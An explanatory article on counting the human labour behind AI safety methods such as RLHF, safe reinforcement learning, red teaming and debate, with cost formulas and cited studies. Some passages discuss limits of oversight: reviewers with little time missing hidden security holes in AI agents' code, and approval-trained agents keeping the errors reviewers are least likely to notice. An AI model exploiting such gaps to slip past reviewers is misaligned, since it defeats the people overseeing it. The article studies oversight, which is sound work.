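# Counting the Cost of Human Oversight When AI Safety Methods Are Compared

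## Where four families of safety methods use human judgement

AI safety methods are techniques for making AI systems behave as people want, or for finding out where they don't. Many depend on human judgement. People compare a model's answers, watch an agent while it learns, try to make a model misbehave, or decide which side of an argument is right. The oversight cost of a method is everything developers and researchers spend on such judgement, either to make the method work or to test it.

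An invented example shows why the cost matters. Two research groups each publish a way to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous chemistry advice. The chatbot still gives such advice in 4% of test conversations with method A and in 3% with method B. Group A paid crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) for six hours in total, while group B had five chemists reading transcripts for four months. Neither group mentions this, so anyone who reads both papers picks B for its lower failure rate. B may be the right choice for a company that can afford the chemists, but the company has no way of knowing that it needs them.

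People act at quite different points in reinforcement learning from human feedback, safe reinforcement learning, red teaming and debate. We need to know where they act in each method to determine what papers disclose about the human work behind their results, and whether the papers' omissions change which method looks better.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody can write that reward down. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, for example, but very few could give a formula for the difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by training on people's preferences between outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated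 robots and Atari games. The researchers ruled out having a person score everything the agent did, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people judged a small sample of the behaviour, and a second neural network learned to predict their preferences for the rest.

People first compare clips of the agent. For each judgement, a person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the pair drops out.

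Next comes the reward model, the network that predicts what people like. It gives a number to each moment of behaviour, and the numbers add up to a total for each clip, R₁ and R₂. The model links these totals to human choices through a formula:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%. The probability is about 73% if clip 1 leads by one point and about 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

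The last part is policy training, in which the agent improves its policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error, using rewards from the reward model. This part involves no human judgement, but the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which produces new clips for people to compare. All three parts therefore ran at the same time in the 2017 system.

Language models go through much the same steps. To train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and those rankings trained the reward model. Policy training used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Finally, labellers rated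 the finished models, so the paper's main result, how often people prefer InstructGPT's answers, also consists of human judgements.

One round of comparisons is often not enough. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that preference data works best when it compares outputs from the current family of models, so old comparisons lose value as the model changes. Lambert adds that a typical contract with a data supplier runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that the first weeks go largely to calibration. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, every such project also has to decide who is fit to judge, how to word the instructions, how to check the answers and what to do when labellers disagree. These decisions take up people's time that a count of labels doesn't include. Newer variants such as direct preference optimization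 drop the separate reward model but still need the comparisons.

### Safe reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and some errors are unacceptable even once. Safe reinforcement learning is training that limits the harm an agent does on the way. In the standard formulation, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, each action earns a reward and may also incur a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The task is to find a policy π that solves

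maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the total reward to expect from the policy, C(π) the total penalty to expect, and d the most penalty that the designers will tolerate. This literature calls the penalty a "cost", which is unfortunate here, because it measures harm by the agent and has nothing to do with hours of human work. People act mainly before training begins, when they define what counts as unsafe and set d.

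When nobody can express the danger as a formula, such as a minimum distance between two cars, a person may have to watch the agent. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested such a scheme on Atari games in which they had declared certain outcomes catastrophic. At every step, the overseer sees the state of the game and the action that the agent is about to take. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. Each judgement is a decision to block an action or let it pass. The overseer makes one at every step, mostly by doing nothing, and has to keep watching even when there is nothing to block, so the number of judgements is a poor measure of effort for this method.

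The system records all these decisions, and a classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate them. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it replaces the person in screening the agent's actions. The agent keeps learning, so it can get into situations that the records don't cover. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds when that happens. Their main result is the number of catastrophes, which they report alongside the agent's score in the game.

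### Red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to measure and repair its weaknesses. Practice varies, and according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes one company's process, which involves human work before, during and after the attack. Staff first choose testers suited to the risks in question, such as scientists, lawyers or people who know a region's politics. They also write instructions, provide an interface and decide which version of the model the testers will see. The testers then write prompts, read the replies and document what they find, usually with a risk category, a severity rating and notes on how they arrived at it. Afterwards staff review the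 findings and turn some of them into automated tests.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the people who do this work range from hired professionals and outsourced contractors to paid crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers. A budget in dollars can miss the volunteers' labour.

Much red teaming is now automated, with one model writing the attacks and often another grading the replies. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 190 were automated and 38 manual. Feffer and colleagues argue that automation "does not remove humans from the loop", because a person still writes the instructions, which limit the harms an exercise can find. A common headline measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to misbehave.

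### Debate

RLHF assumes that labellers can tell which answer is better. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant for questions where they can't, at least without help. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The hope is that telling the truth is the winning strategy when both debaters play as well as they can.

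Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine sets of questions. For some of these, the debaters could read an article that the judge never saw. They quoted passages from it, and a software tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The judge read the exchange and picked one of two answers, which counts as one judgement. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. The main measure is judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the correct answer. Researchers need questions with known answers to compute it, and Lambert notes that people still have to create such answer keys.

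In some earlier debate experiments, people both debated and judged. Kenton and colleagues used language models in every role, including judge, partly to save money. Their experiment therefore needed almost no human judging, although debate is meant to help human judges. If developers trained models by debate, they would use the judge's verdicts as the reward and would need a steady supply of them.

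The table sets the human roles in the four families side by side.

| Family | What the person does | One judgement | When people are needed | Usual headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Compares or ranks outputs; often writes example answers first | A preference between two outputs | Repeatedly, as the model changes, and again for testing | How often people prefer the model's outputs |
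| Safe reinforcement learning | Defines what is unsafe in advance, or watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions | A decision to block or allow one action | Once, to set the limits; with an overseer, continuously at first and perhaps again later | Number of catastrophes or size of the penalty, next to reward |
| Red teaming | Writes attacks, reads replies, rates and documents failures | A verdict on whether a reply is a failure, and how serious | Repeatedly, for new models and new safeguards | Attack success rate |
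| Debate | Reads the arguments, may ask questions, decides | A verdict on one debate | Once per question in a test; repeatedly if verdicts train the debaters | Judge accuracy |

### AI feedback and the work that remains

In each of these families, a model can take over part of the person's job. The reward model stands in for the labeller, the Blocker for the overseer, attacking models for human attackers, and model judges for human judges. The reward model and the Blocker still learn from human decisions, whereas in AI feedback a model supplies the original judgements too.

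The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model applies it in two ways, which Lambert describes. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and is then trained on the revised answers. In the second, a model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replace human preferences in training the reward model, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged.

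The obvious attraction of AI feedback is its price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated a narrower gap, 67 cents against 6. The paper notes that its estimate excludes the costs of training the labellers, paying experts where the task needs them, and setting up the AI labelling. The first two would raise the human cost and the third the AI cost, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller than the published one.

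Another argument for Constitutional AI, made in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that it adapts more easily when a developer changes its policy. Human labellers have to learn the new rules and then label many outputs again, whereas under Constitutional AI the developer edits a principle and reruns the model. The paper adds that people get tired and distracted, which makes their feedback noisier.

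People are still needed, but their work moves to writing the principles, which can be fiddly. In *C3AI* (2025), a language model turned 185 statements into principles, and the researchers then read them all and changed roughly one in nine by hand. One draft told the model to choose the response that "seems like a friend", when the assistant, not the response, should seem friendly.

People also have to check the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies two points where Constitutional AI uses human judgement, first in choosing the principles and then in assessing whether outputs comply with them. The assessment is easy to skip but probably matters more than it seems to, because AI feedback is prone to bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Collecting more labels tends to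 average out noise but not bias. A model that misreads a principle can misread it the same way every time, so more AI labels won't reveal the problem and a person has to look for it.

Some developers split the labelling between people and a model. Lambert cites studies in which people label a set of hard cases and a model labels the rest. This sharply reduces the number of human judgements, but the remaining ones are presumably slower to make, so the hours people spend would fall less sharply.

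*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing a large labelling budget with the developer's work on principles. This may well be a good trade, but it is hard to see from outside because each additional judgement costs almost nothing and the remaining human work doesn't grow with the number of labels. A paper can truthfully state that it used no human preference labels even if someone spent weeks writing the principles and checking how the model applied them.

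## What counts as the cost of human oversight

A definition of oversight cost has to start with the hours people work and what those hours cost, because a count of labels leaves out work such as writing principles.

### The formula

In the simplest case, labellers with similar skills and pay judge a batch of items, and nobody does anything else. Their working time is

items × judges per item × time per judgement

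If three people each spend two minutes judging each of 500 answers, the total is 50 hours. The time per judgement runs from opening an item to submitting the judgement, including any waiting in between.

Real projects need more hours than this. Before the labelling starts, someone recruits the labellers, writes the instructions, trains people and runs a pilot. These are the fixed hours. During the labelling or afterwards, someone inspects a sample of the judgements and settles disagreements, which adds checking hours. Multiplying all these hours by a pay rate turns them into money. A chemist and a crowdworker earn very different amounts, so each skill level gets its own calculation. Two items come on top: the fees of the platform that supplies the workers, and machine assistance, such as a model that drafts labels for people to correct. Altogether:

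oversight cost = sum over skill levels of [pay rate × (fixed hours + items × judges per item × time per judgement + checking hours)] + platform fees + machine assistance

Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, price an imaginary project with nearly the same ingredients. It collects 10,000 labels for how news articles portray particular people and organisations. Experts at €100 an hour spend 40 hours on guidelines and a pilot, 8 on supervision, and about 33 on reviewing a tenth of the labels. Annotators at €25 an hour spend 16 hours in training and about 458 reading and labelling. The formula gives

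experts: €100 × (48 + 33.3) = €8,133

annotators: €25 × (16 + 458.3) = €11,858

or about €20,000 in all. The inputs are assumptions, but they show why the skill levels have to stay apart: the experts work 15% of the hours and account for 41% of the money.

### What labels, hours, money and days each hide

A count of labels is easy to report but is a poor measure of effort. Suppose two studies with ordinary designs each report 1,000 labelled answers. In study A, one person judges each answer in 36 seconds, with no training or checking, which takes 10 hours. In study B, three people each spend a minute and a half judging every answer, and their majority verdict counts as one label. The judging takes 75 hours, training takes 15 and checking takes 10, for a total of 100. Study B therefore uses ten times as many hours as study A to produce the same number of labels.

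Real figures vary about as widely. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preferences between pairs of answers, judging one pair took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people who each judged 100 items for harmlessness. A plain judgement took 56 seconds on average, but the total rose to 365 seconds when people also explained their reasoning aloud afterwards. At those rates, all 2,100 judgements would take about 33 hours without explanations and 213 hours with them.

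This problem has long existed in active learning, a family of techniques that pick the most informative items for people to label, to reduce the number of labels needed. According to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022), most of this work assumes that every label costs the same. But the techniques tend to pick difficult and ambiguous items, which can take longer to judge, so halving the number of labels may save much less than half the time. The survey concludes that actual annotation time is probably the best measure of cost. *FOCAL* (2023), a video dataset, also counts the time people spend checking quality.

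A total of hours also leaves out who worked them and on what. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of accounting tasks for testing AI, took auditors a little over 1,100 hours to build. That figure is far more informative than a count of tasks, but it combines design, answer keys and refining the scoring guides, so a reader can't work out how many hours one more task would take.

The monetary cost of oversight reflects annotators' skill to some extent, but also local wages. *TRACER* (2026) reports a rate of 50 yuan an hour (roughly $7) for trained annotators, while a British platform recommends £9 (about $12). The same budget buys about 70% more hours at the lower rate.

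Researchers can also apply a price per label to work very different from the work it was based on. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine-made training data at equal budgets. It prices human data at $1.30 per example, an earlier project's crowdwork bill divided by its number of examples, and applies that price to several datasets collected under quite different conditions. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the figure an estimate of what it would cost to commission such data. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 examples at $1.30 each, but between about 1,400 and 10,000 at the 10 to 70 cents per pair reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Machine-made examples, at one or two cents each, are still much cheaper, but how much cheaper depends heavily on which price for human data is right.

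Calendar delay, the number of days until the last usable judgement arrives, is reported separately from the formula. Fifty crowdworkers can finish 100 hours of work in an afternoon, while one specialist with ten free hours a week needs ten weeks. Adding that delay to a sum in euros would require a price per week, which differs between developers.

### Fixed and marginal cost

The fixed cost stays the same however many judgements people make, while the marginal cost is the cost of one more judgement. In the imaginary news project, setup costs €5,200 and each label adds about €1.48. The average cost per label is €6.68 for 1,000 labels, €2.00 for 10,000 and €1.53 for 100,000. A small team that budgets with a large project's average will run out of money. This is one reason Chatterjee and colleagues warn against hiding the cost of training and supervision in a rate per label.

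Whether a cost is fixed depends on what one is counting. For someone who uses the finished classifier, the whole €20,000 is fixed, including the cost of the labels. This comes to €2 per decision if the classifier makes 10,000 decisions and 0.2 cents if it makes ten million.

Some costs are fixed per person, not per project. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about their own relevant experience before each labelled ten posts for possible hate speech. If the conversation takes ten minutes, it adds a minute to each label, but it would add only three seconds if each person labelled 200 posts. Hiring twice as many people to finish sooner also doubles this overhead. This matters most where training is long. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) names training as the largest single cost of its video captions.

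The marginal cost can also change as the work goes on. People usually get faster with practice, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes a study in which people correcting machine-drawn outlines in images took longer in later rounds, perhaps because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. A total extrapolated from the time spent on the first hundred items can therefore be too high or too low.

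### Research labour and operating labour

Research labour is human work done only because researchers want to measure something, while operating labour is work the method would still need in real use. The test is whether someone would still have to do the job if a company had adopted the method and nobody were writing a paper about it. Writing answer keys for debate experiments is research labour, because the questions in real use would have no key. Blocking an agent's catastrophic actions in an Atari game is operating labour, because a new agent in a new game needs watching until the Blocker can take over.

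Chatterjee and colleagues make the same distinction for computing. They used 139 hours of processor time on 180 training runs to compare ways of collecting data, and they point out that this is the time needed for the comparison, not for using any one of them.

Labour is hard to classify when a person plays a role in the experiment that a model would play in use. In some early debate experiments, people argued both sides. Nobody proposes to employ human debaters when the method is in use, so by the test above their hours are research labour. The judge's time spent reading and deciding is operating labour. But if the judge waits ten minutes while a human debater writes an argument that a model would produce in seconds, most of that wait is research labour too.

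A cost estimate can also be too low. Kenton and colleagues used models as judges, so a company that wants human verdicts would have to pay people to do that work.

Classifying the debaters' hours as research labour also assumes that models will do the job well enough. If the models' arguments turn out to need human editing, some of those hours would count as operating labour. It is sensible to list the debaters' hours under research labour, state the assumption that a model will replace them, and enter the model's running cost under machine assistance.

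### A real bill for 5,000 labels

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, April 2026) is one of the few papers that itemise spending on human judgement. It compares human and model labels for training hate-speech classifiers. Six people recruited through the platform Prolific earned £9 an hour to label 5,000 German TikTok comments. They judged whether each comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively.

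| Item | Comments × judges | Judgements | Paid hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | 50 × 6 | 300 | 2 | £18 | 6% |
| Pilot | 200 × 6 | 1,200 | 6 | £54 | 17% |
| Main task | 950 × 3 and 3,800 × 1 | 6,650 | 18 | £162 | 52% |
| Platform fee | – | – | – | £77.92 | 25% |
| Total | 5,000 comments | 8,150 | 26 | £311.92 | 100% |

A budget for the main task alone would cover only about 52% of the total cost. The cost of a label depends on how it is calculated: 2.4 pence for main-task pay per main-task judgement, 3.8 pence for the total cost per judgement, or 6.2 pence for the total cost per comment. Everyone was paid the same amount regardless of speed, so the hours paid for may differ from the hours worked.

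The human labels cost $416. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, labelled a pool of 25,974 comments for $28. Hakimi and colleagues put model labelling at roughly one-tenth of the human cost. They compare the $28 with $316, the share of the human bill that they assign to the 3,800 comments used for training. The other 1,200 human-labelled comments were used to tune and test the classifiers.

That split treats all comments alike, but each training comment received one judgement and each test comment received three or six. Splitting each phase's pay in proportion to the number of judgements gives about $165 for the training labels and $251 for the test set. The human training labels then cost about six times as much as the model's, instead of eleven.

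The classifiers trained on model labels also needed the human test set. If its cost is counted on both sides, the comparison is $416 against $279, a saving of a third. Whether to count it depends on how much of the labelling was done only for the research. A company might manage with fewer than 1,200 test comments, but it could hardly trust the model's labels without any, and Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential as evaluators.

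The ledger leaves out several things:

- an earlier pilot in which ten people answered a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant
- pay for two recruits who took the qualification test and didn't make the cut
- the time of an expert who relabelled 120 comments as a check
- the researchers' own work on the instructions.

The first three are probably small at these rates. The researchers' time may well cost more than everything in the table. Hakimi and colleagues exclude design costs on both sides because the model and the people received identical guidelines. That is reasonable for their comparison, but it means the model started with instructions that people had already improved. Agreement in the single-question pilot was so poor that the researchers split the question in two, and the two-question version later gave better model labels as well, at least for small training sets.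 A team that began with a model alone would have had to discover some other way that splitting the question helps.

Classifiers trained on 3,800 cheap GPT-5.2 labels did about as well as those trained on the human labels, or slightly better. With the full pool, they beat the human-trained classifiers when built from three of the four starting language models, and did worse when built from the fourth. Results also depended on which model did the labelling. The expert agreed with the human majority on 88% of the 120 comments but with a second model, Qwen3.5, on only 76%, mostly because Qwen3.5 flagged comments as hostile that the expert didn't.

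Classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 11–30% for those trained on the full pool of GPT-5.2 labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to people would therefore catch fewer of the mistakes if its classifier was trained on model labels. Some of the money saved on labelling could then be spent on extra hours of checking, under a budget that nobody connects with the labelling.

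### How instructions and bonuses change the bill

The formula treats the time per judgement as fixed, but an employer can change both that time and the quality of the judgements. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested this in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* by having 307 people each sort 100 photographs of building entrances into those a wheelchair user could manage and those with a barrier. The experiment uses a distinction between rules and standards from the economics of law. A rule specifies in advance what is allowed ("no driving above 55 miles per hour"), while a standard leaves that decision to whoever applies it ("no excessive speed"). Rules take more work to write, but in theory the extra work is worthwhile when many similar cases follow.

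Some participants received the standard that the entrance must be accessible without help. Others received rules about steps, kerbs and handrails, and a third group received an incomplete version of those rules. Half of all participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. The last column below shows the time per image divided by the accuracy.

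| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 | 3.16 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 | 3.92 |

Rules slowed people down by 15% but cut errors from 25 to 14 per hundred images, so the time per correct answer was almost unchanged. The bonus raised accuracy by two percentage points, but it added 27% more time and the expense of paying it. Incomplete rules gave 76.8% accuracy, barely better than the standard.

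Laux and colleagues didn't measure the cost of writing the rules, which is a fixed cost. If writing them took 20 hours, that would add 12 minutes per image for 100 images, but less than a second per image for 100,000. The gain in accuracy should also be discounted, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. They reply that people with the rules still made mistakes, and that the rules came from German building codes. That's a fair reply for wheelchair access, but a similar gain seems less likely on questions where competent people disagree about the definition.

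When labelling takes longer, an employer who pays by the hour spends more. If the contract sets a fixed price per image, the employer spends the same amount and the labeller works more hours for the same pay. A paper that reports only money would miss those extra hours.

A bonus also requires checking the quality of the work, and a small check is noisy. If an employer inspects ten answers and pays the bonus when at least eight are correct, someone who is right 75% of the time still wins it 53% of the time, and someone who is right 85% of the time misses it 18% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives how much an employer loses by seeing only a sample of the work. Doubling the number of inspected judgements roughly halves the loss if pay rises steadily with measured quality, but cuts it by only about a third if the bonus is all-or-nothing. An employer who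 spends fewer hours on checking therefore also benefits less from the bonus.

Bonuses for checking an AI system's work are harder to design when the system is nearly always right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) starts from Bastani and Cachon's result that, if pay depends on final accuracy, the payment needed to keep people attentive grows in inverse proportion to the system's error rate. Suppose checking one item properly takes 5 cents' worth of effort. A reward of 50 cents per caught error makes the effort worthwhile if one item in ten is wrong, but the reward has to be $50 if one in a thousand is wrong. The paper proposes mixing in audited test items and paying a bonus for handling those well, so that the incentive depends on how often the test items appear rather than on how often the system fails. Someone has to prepare these items and everyone has to work through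 them, which adds fixed hours and extra judgements to the cost of oversight.

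## How to compare methods that need different amounts of human work

The method with the higher score often needs more human work. Researchers can account for this by holding either the work or the score equal. They can give each method the same amount of human work and compare the scores, or set a target score and compare how much human work each method needs to reach it.

One result per method is rarely enough for a comparison, because developers can usually raise a method's score by buying more labels or more careful checking. The function s(x) gives the score that a method reaches with an oversight budget of x.

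### Fixed budgets, fixed scores and the frontier

The score at a fixed budget is s(x) for one chosen x. It suits a developer who has 500 hours of labelling available and wants the best model they can produce. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, use it to compare rules for choosing which pairs of answers people should judge. Their best rule, which borrows from Swiss-system tournaments, clearly beats the others when the budget is tight. The measure is undefined if a method can't run on the chosen budget, for example because training the labellers takes 600 hours. The result also depends heavily on the choice of x where scores are still rising steeply.

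The budget at a fixed score is the smallest x at which s(x) reaches a target. It suits someone who needs a certain quality and wants to use as little human work as possible. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), for example, the user sets the largest acceptable share of wrong labels. The method then collects as few expert labels as it can while staying within that limit with high probability, mostly by sending experts the items on which a model is least certain. The measure is undefined if a method doesn't reach the target at any budget.

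Unlike those two measures, the frontier doesn't require anyone to choose a number first. A method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as good on both hours of human work and score, and better on at least one. Suppose method P scores 80% with 10 hours of human work, Q scores 90% with 40 hours, and R scores 85% with 50 hours. R is off the frontier because Q takes fewer hours and scores higher. P and Q are both on it, and choosing between them depends on whether ten more points are worth 30 more hours.

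Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show that AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human work to reach the same target. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and every answer below a threshold went to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of answers right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% on 375 held-out cases, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician for 147 of them and Sonnet 5 for 111. Sonnet 5 needed less help because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

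Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians review these cases. Under that assumption, no system could reach a target above 90%, so the budget for a 95% target is undefined for all 16 systems. They also measure the budget in cases rather than hours.

Comparing systems at a single target can also mislead. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet to meet the target, humans had to review 61.9% of cases for Qwen and only 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's thresholds come in large steps, and the one that met the target overshot it by 11 points. This is why Chatrath and colleagues prefer to compare systems over the whole range of targets.

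### Is the aim to save human time or to judge the unjudgeable?

How much these measures matter depends on what oversight methods are for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight, the usual name for this area of research. The 2016 definition is making good use of limited human oversight, and the 2022 definition is supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills involved.

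The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris defended something close to the older definition in a 2024 post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks the more central case is an AI system that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand after enough investigation, whereas discussions of the subject tend to imagine a system whose actions no human could understand. People don't have time to investigate every action that thoroughly, so a good oversight method gives better supervision for the same human time, or the same supervision for less.

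Suppose AI agents submit 10,000 code changes a month and a company has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, or six minutes per change. A reviewer with a whole day might find a hidden security hole that a reviewer with six minutes would miss, but spending a day on every change would take 80,000 hours a month. The budget per action is what matters in practice, and it will be far below what the company could spend on one action if it had to.

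Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between unaffordable and impossible checks stops mattering when an action is so subtle that checking it would use up the project's entire budget. The argument is mainly about AI systems that aren't much smarter than people, which Shlegeris considers a large source of risk.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about judgements that extra time won't improve. They examine the plan of having AI agents do much of the research on making future AI systems safe. Some of that research, such as deciding how far an experiment on a weaker model applies to a stronger one, has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. If reviewers share a mistaken assumption, hiring more of them produces more agreement with the mistake. Training agents on human approval makes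 the problem worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. People may also be unable to understand some arguments about very capable systems.

The two views lead to different accounts of cost. If Shlegeris is right about a task, a method should save human time, and a paper that reports judges' accuracy without their hours leaves out an important part of its result. Ideally, it would report accuracy for several amounts of human time per judgement. It should also report how long each judgement takes to arrive, since Shlegeris points out that slow reviews can leave agents waiting even when there are enough reviewers.

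If Bowkis and colleagues are right about a task, the curve flattens below the target score, so no budget is large enough to reach it. The score may also be unreliable, because without an answer key researchers may have to use human approval instead, which can rise with the budget while correctness stays the same.

Methods that need no human labels are a good test of this, because nothing can beat them on cost alone. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried several in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, along with methods that learn only from labels on easy tasks. On a set of political claims, most methods picked up a claim's political leaning instead of its truth. No technique did reliably well across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden in real use, because people would use these methods where they have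 no correct answers to check against. A developer who wants to trust one would have to pay people to build realistic tests with known answers. That work would count as operating labour, although writing answer keys usually counts as research labour.

Researchers can partly test which view fits a given task by giving reviewers ten times as long and seeing whether their accuracy improves. There is little evidence from industry so far, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

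### Few good labels or many cheap ones

Shlegeris also asked for research on the trade-off between the quality and the number of labels. If large models learn from very few examples, it might be best to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off later the same year in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*.

Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B, a mid-sized language model of the time, to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. Good labels were the tests' own correct answers. Weak labels came from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which stood in for a cheap and unreliable labeller. In the main comparison, they assumed that a good label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. They use the dollar as a unit tied to one good label, and they expect real labels for hard problems to cost orders of magnitude more.

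The basic method trains the model on weak labels first and good labels second. Of its three variants, one puts two worked examples in the prompt, one rewards confident answers during the weak-label stage, and one buys good labels only for the questions on which the model is least certain. A fifth method does no training and just puts labelled examples in the prompt. For each budget, Mallen and Belrose tried different mixes of labels and reported the best.

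The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three tests, with the standard deviation across three runs. The brackets give the share of weak labels in the best mix.

| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | – | 60 ± 3 (100%) | 70 ± 2 (100%) | 77 ± 2 (90%) | 82 ± 2 (30%) | 87 ± 1 (0%) |
| + two examples in the prompt | – | 63 ± 7 (100%) | 75 ± 2 (100%) | 77 ± 3 (90%) | 84 ± 1 (30%) | 88 ± 1 (0%) |
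| + reward for confidence | – | 59 ± 2 (100%) | 69 ± 3 (100%) | 76 ± 3 (90%) | 82 ± 2 (90%) | 86 ± 1 (0%) |
| + good labels where uncertain | – | 60 ± 2 (100%) | 70 ± 2 (100%) | 79 ± 1 (90%) | 82 ± 2 (90%) | 87 ± 1 (0%) |
| Examples in the prompt only | 58 ± 5 (100%) | 58 ± 5 (100%) | 58 ± 5 (100%) | 58 ± 5 (100%) | 58 ± 5 (100%) | 58 ± 5 (100%) |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three budget regimes. Up to about $64, a developer can't afford enough labels, whether weak or good, so the best plan is to buy only weak ones, since the money buys more of them. Between about $256 and $512, the developer can buy so many weak labels that more would add little, and the best plan is to buy many weak labels and some good ones. From about $1,024, the developer can afford enough good labels to do without weak ones.

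The last boundary is less sharp than that, because at $1,025 every method in the table that involves training still did best with some weak labels. But the figures in brackets are based on the number of labels, not their cost. A weak label costs 10 cents and a good one costs $1, so a mix with 90% weak labels spends roughly half its money on good ones, and a mix with 30% weak labels spends about 96% on them.

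The table contains both kinds of undefined result. At $5, the four training methods have no score. The prompt-only method stays at 58% at any budget, so its budget for reaching 70% is undefined. The same difference can also look small on one measure and large on the other. At $65, adding two examples to the prompt raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. The basic method, without the examples, needs more than $65 and perhaps as much as $257 to reach 75%.

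Buying good labels where the model is uncertain beats adding examples to the prompt at a budget of $257, by 79% to 77%, but loses at $1,025, by 82% to 84%. A reversal like this would mean that neither method is better at every budget, and that a paper's conclusion could depend on the budget used.

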